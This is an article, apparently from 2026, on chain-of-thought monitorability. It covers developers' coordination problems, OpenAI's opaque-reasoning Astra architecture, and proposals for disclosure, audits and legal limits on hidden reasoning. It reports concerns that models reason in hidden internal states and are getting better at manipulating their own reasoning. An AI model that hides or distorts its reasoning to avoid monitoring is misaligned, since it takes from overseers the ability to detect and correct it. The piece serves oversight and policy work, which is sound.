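Some of the people protected by readable reasoning have no say in which AI system is bought, while any loss in capability falls on the developer who preserves it. Davies and Bearman describe the resulting coordination problem. Most frontier developers seem to consider monitorability important, but each may hesitate to give up capability for it without assurance that competitors will too. If opaque systems turn out to be even slightly better, their success will depend largely on whether developers can agree to keep reasoning readable and verify that others are doing so. This is easier when the gap in capability is small, because a developer gains less by breaking the agreement.

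In a 2025 position paper, Korbak and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organizations recommended that developers measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a developer could use an earlier version of the model.

They thought a developer might reasonably give up some monitorability, for example by using process supervision that made a model much better aligned and only slightly harder to monitor.

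The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose founders include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, discusses giving up capability more directly. In an issue brief also called *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, it suggests that a developer might reject a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. It also recommends architectures that need written reasoning for long computations, "all else equal", a condition seldom met when developers compete.

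Astra strained these norms. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research feared that if OpenAI took looping further, it could massively increase recurrence, which would destroy monitorability. Ryan Greenblatt was most concerned that developers would naturally continue until models reasoned almost entirely in internal states. Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra than about the precedent it set for other companies.

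Pachocki replied publicly that he wanted to "prevent a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", as quoted in Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026). Confused reporting could start a race even if no company wanted one, because a developer that wrongly believes a competitor has given up readable reasoning has a reason to give it up too.

In *An Alien Mind*, published a few days later, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI was becoming less able to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring, for three reasons:

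- Models increasingly reason while they communicate with people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise many of these exchanges, which makes it harder to keep training pressure off the reasoning.
- Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- Better pretraining lets models do more without writing their reasoning down.

Pachocki concluded that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. His essay calls for voluntary slowdowns until developers have shared safety standards, and for auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce them. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* (2026) reports that Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, welcomed voluntary slowdowns but thought it hard to rely on every developer to slow down.

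Some people doubt that the chain of thought is worth coordinating around. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI considers it too fragile to be a long-term safeguard and says strategies that require it to stay legible are doomed. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that people shouldn't break something useful early just because it will break eventually, especially when they have no replacement.

### Proposals for disclosure and legal duties

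Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would help developers find out what their competitors are doing. It asks AI companies to:

- report the opaque serial depth of their near-frontier models, including internal prototypes, and have outsiders verify the figures
- share evidence about monitorability regularly, for example every six months, and give outside experts the unredacted results
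- publish a policy on how they trade performance against monitorability.

Outsiders could verify the depth figures without seeing the architecture. Redwood thinks interviews with employees could be enough if whistleblowers could also contact the verifiers. It also suggests measuring how much a new method improves capability without chain of thought compared with overall capability. That would show whether a developer had gained general capability or mainly hidden reasoning, which outsiders can't determine for Astra.

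Davies and Bearman propose five indicators: outside access to the chain of thought and details of the architecture, legibility, faithfulness, the share of harmful behavior that monitors miss, and how much better monitors do when they can read the reasoning as well as the actions. None of the three developers they audited reports all five, but each has been reported by at least one of them. Davies and Bearman doubt that disclosure is enough, since OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor and released it anyway.

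*AI 2040 Transparency Plan* (2026) goes much further. Under its "total research transparency", the public would immediately see almost all algorithmic secrets, experiments and training runs. Developers could then easily tell whether a competitor had switched to opaque reasoning, but they could also copy the method. Achiam has warned that publishing technical methods spreads frontier capabilities.

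Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that the EU's code of practice already turns the reporting that Korbak and colleagues recommended into a filing to the EU's AI Office. In the United States, the legal scholars O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that scrutiny shouldn't be given up for more capability. In the invented market, a buyer who was liable for damage to third parties, and so had to pay the full $200 for each mistake, would prefer the legible system.

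A binding limit on hidden reasoning would need a number, and experts disagree widely about what it should be. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes a definition by Fabien Roger of Anthropic, under which a system still relies mainly on text if it performs no more than 100,000 consecutive operations between readable points. By Roger's count, GPT-3 performs about 400 per token, so a looped version could pass through all its layers 250 times and still qualify. Geoffrey Irving of AISI objects that the specialists he has consulted say a limit on depth achieves little unless it is very low. OpenAI has promised to accept no further loss of monitorability beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to demonstrate alignment, but Astra's system card doesn't specify the limit.
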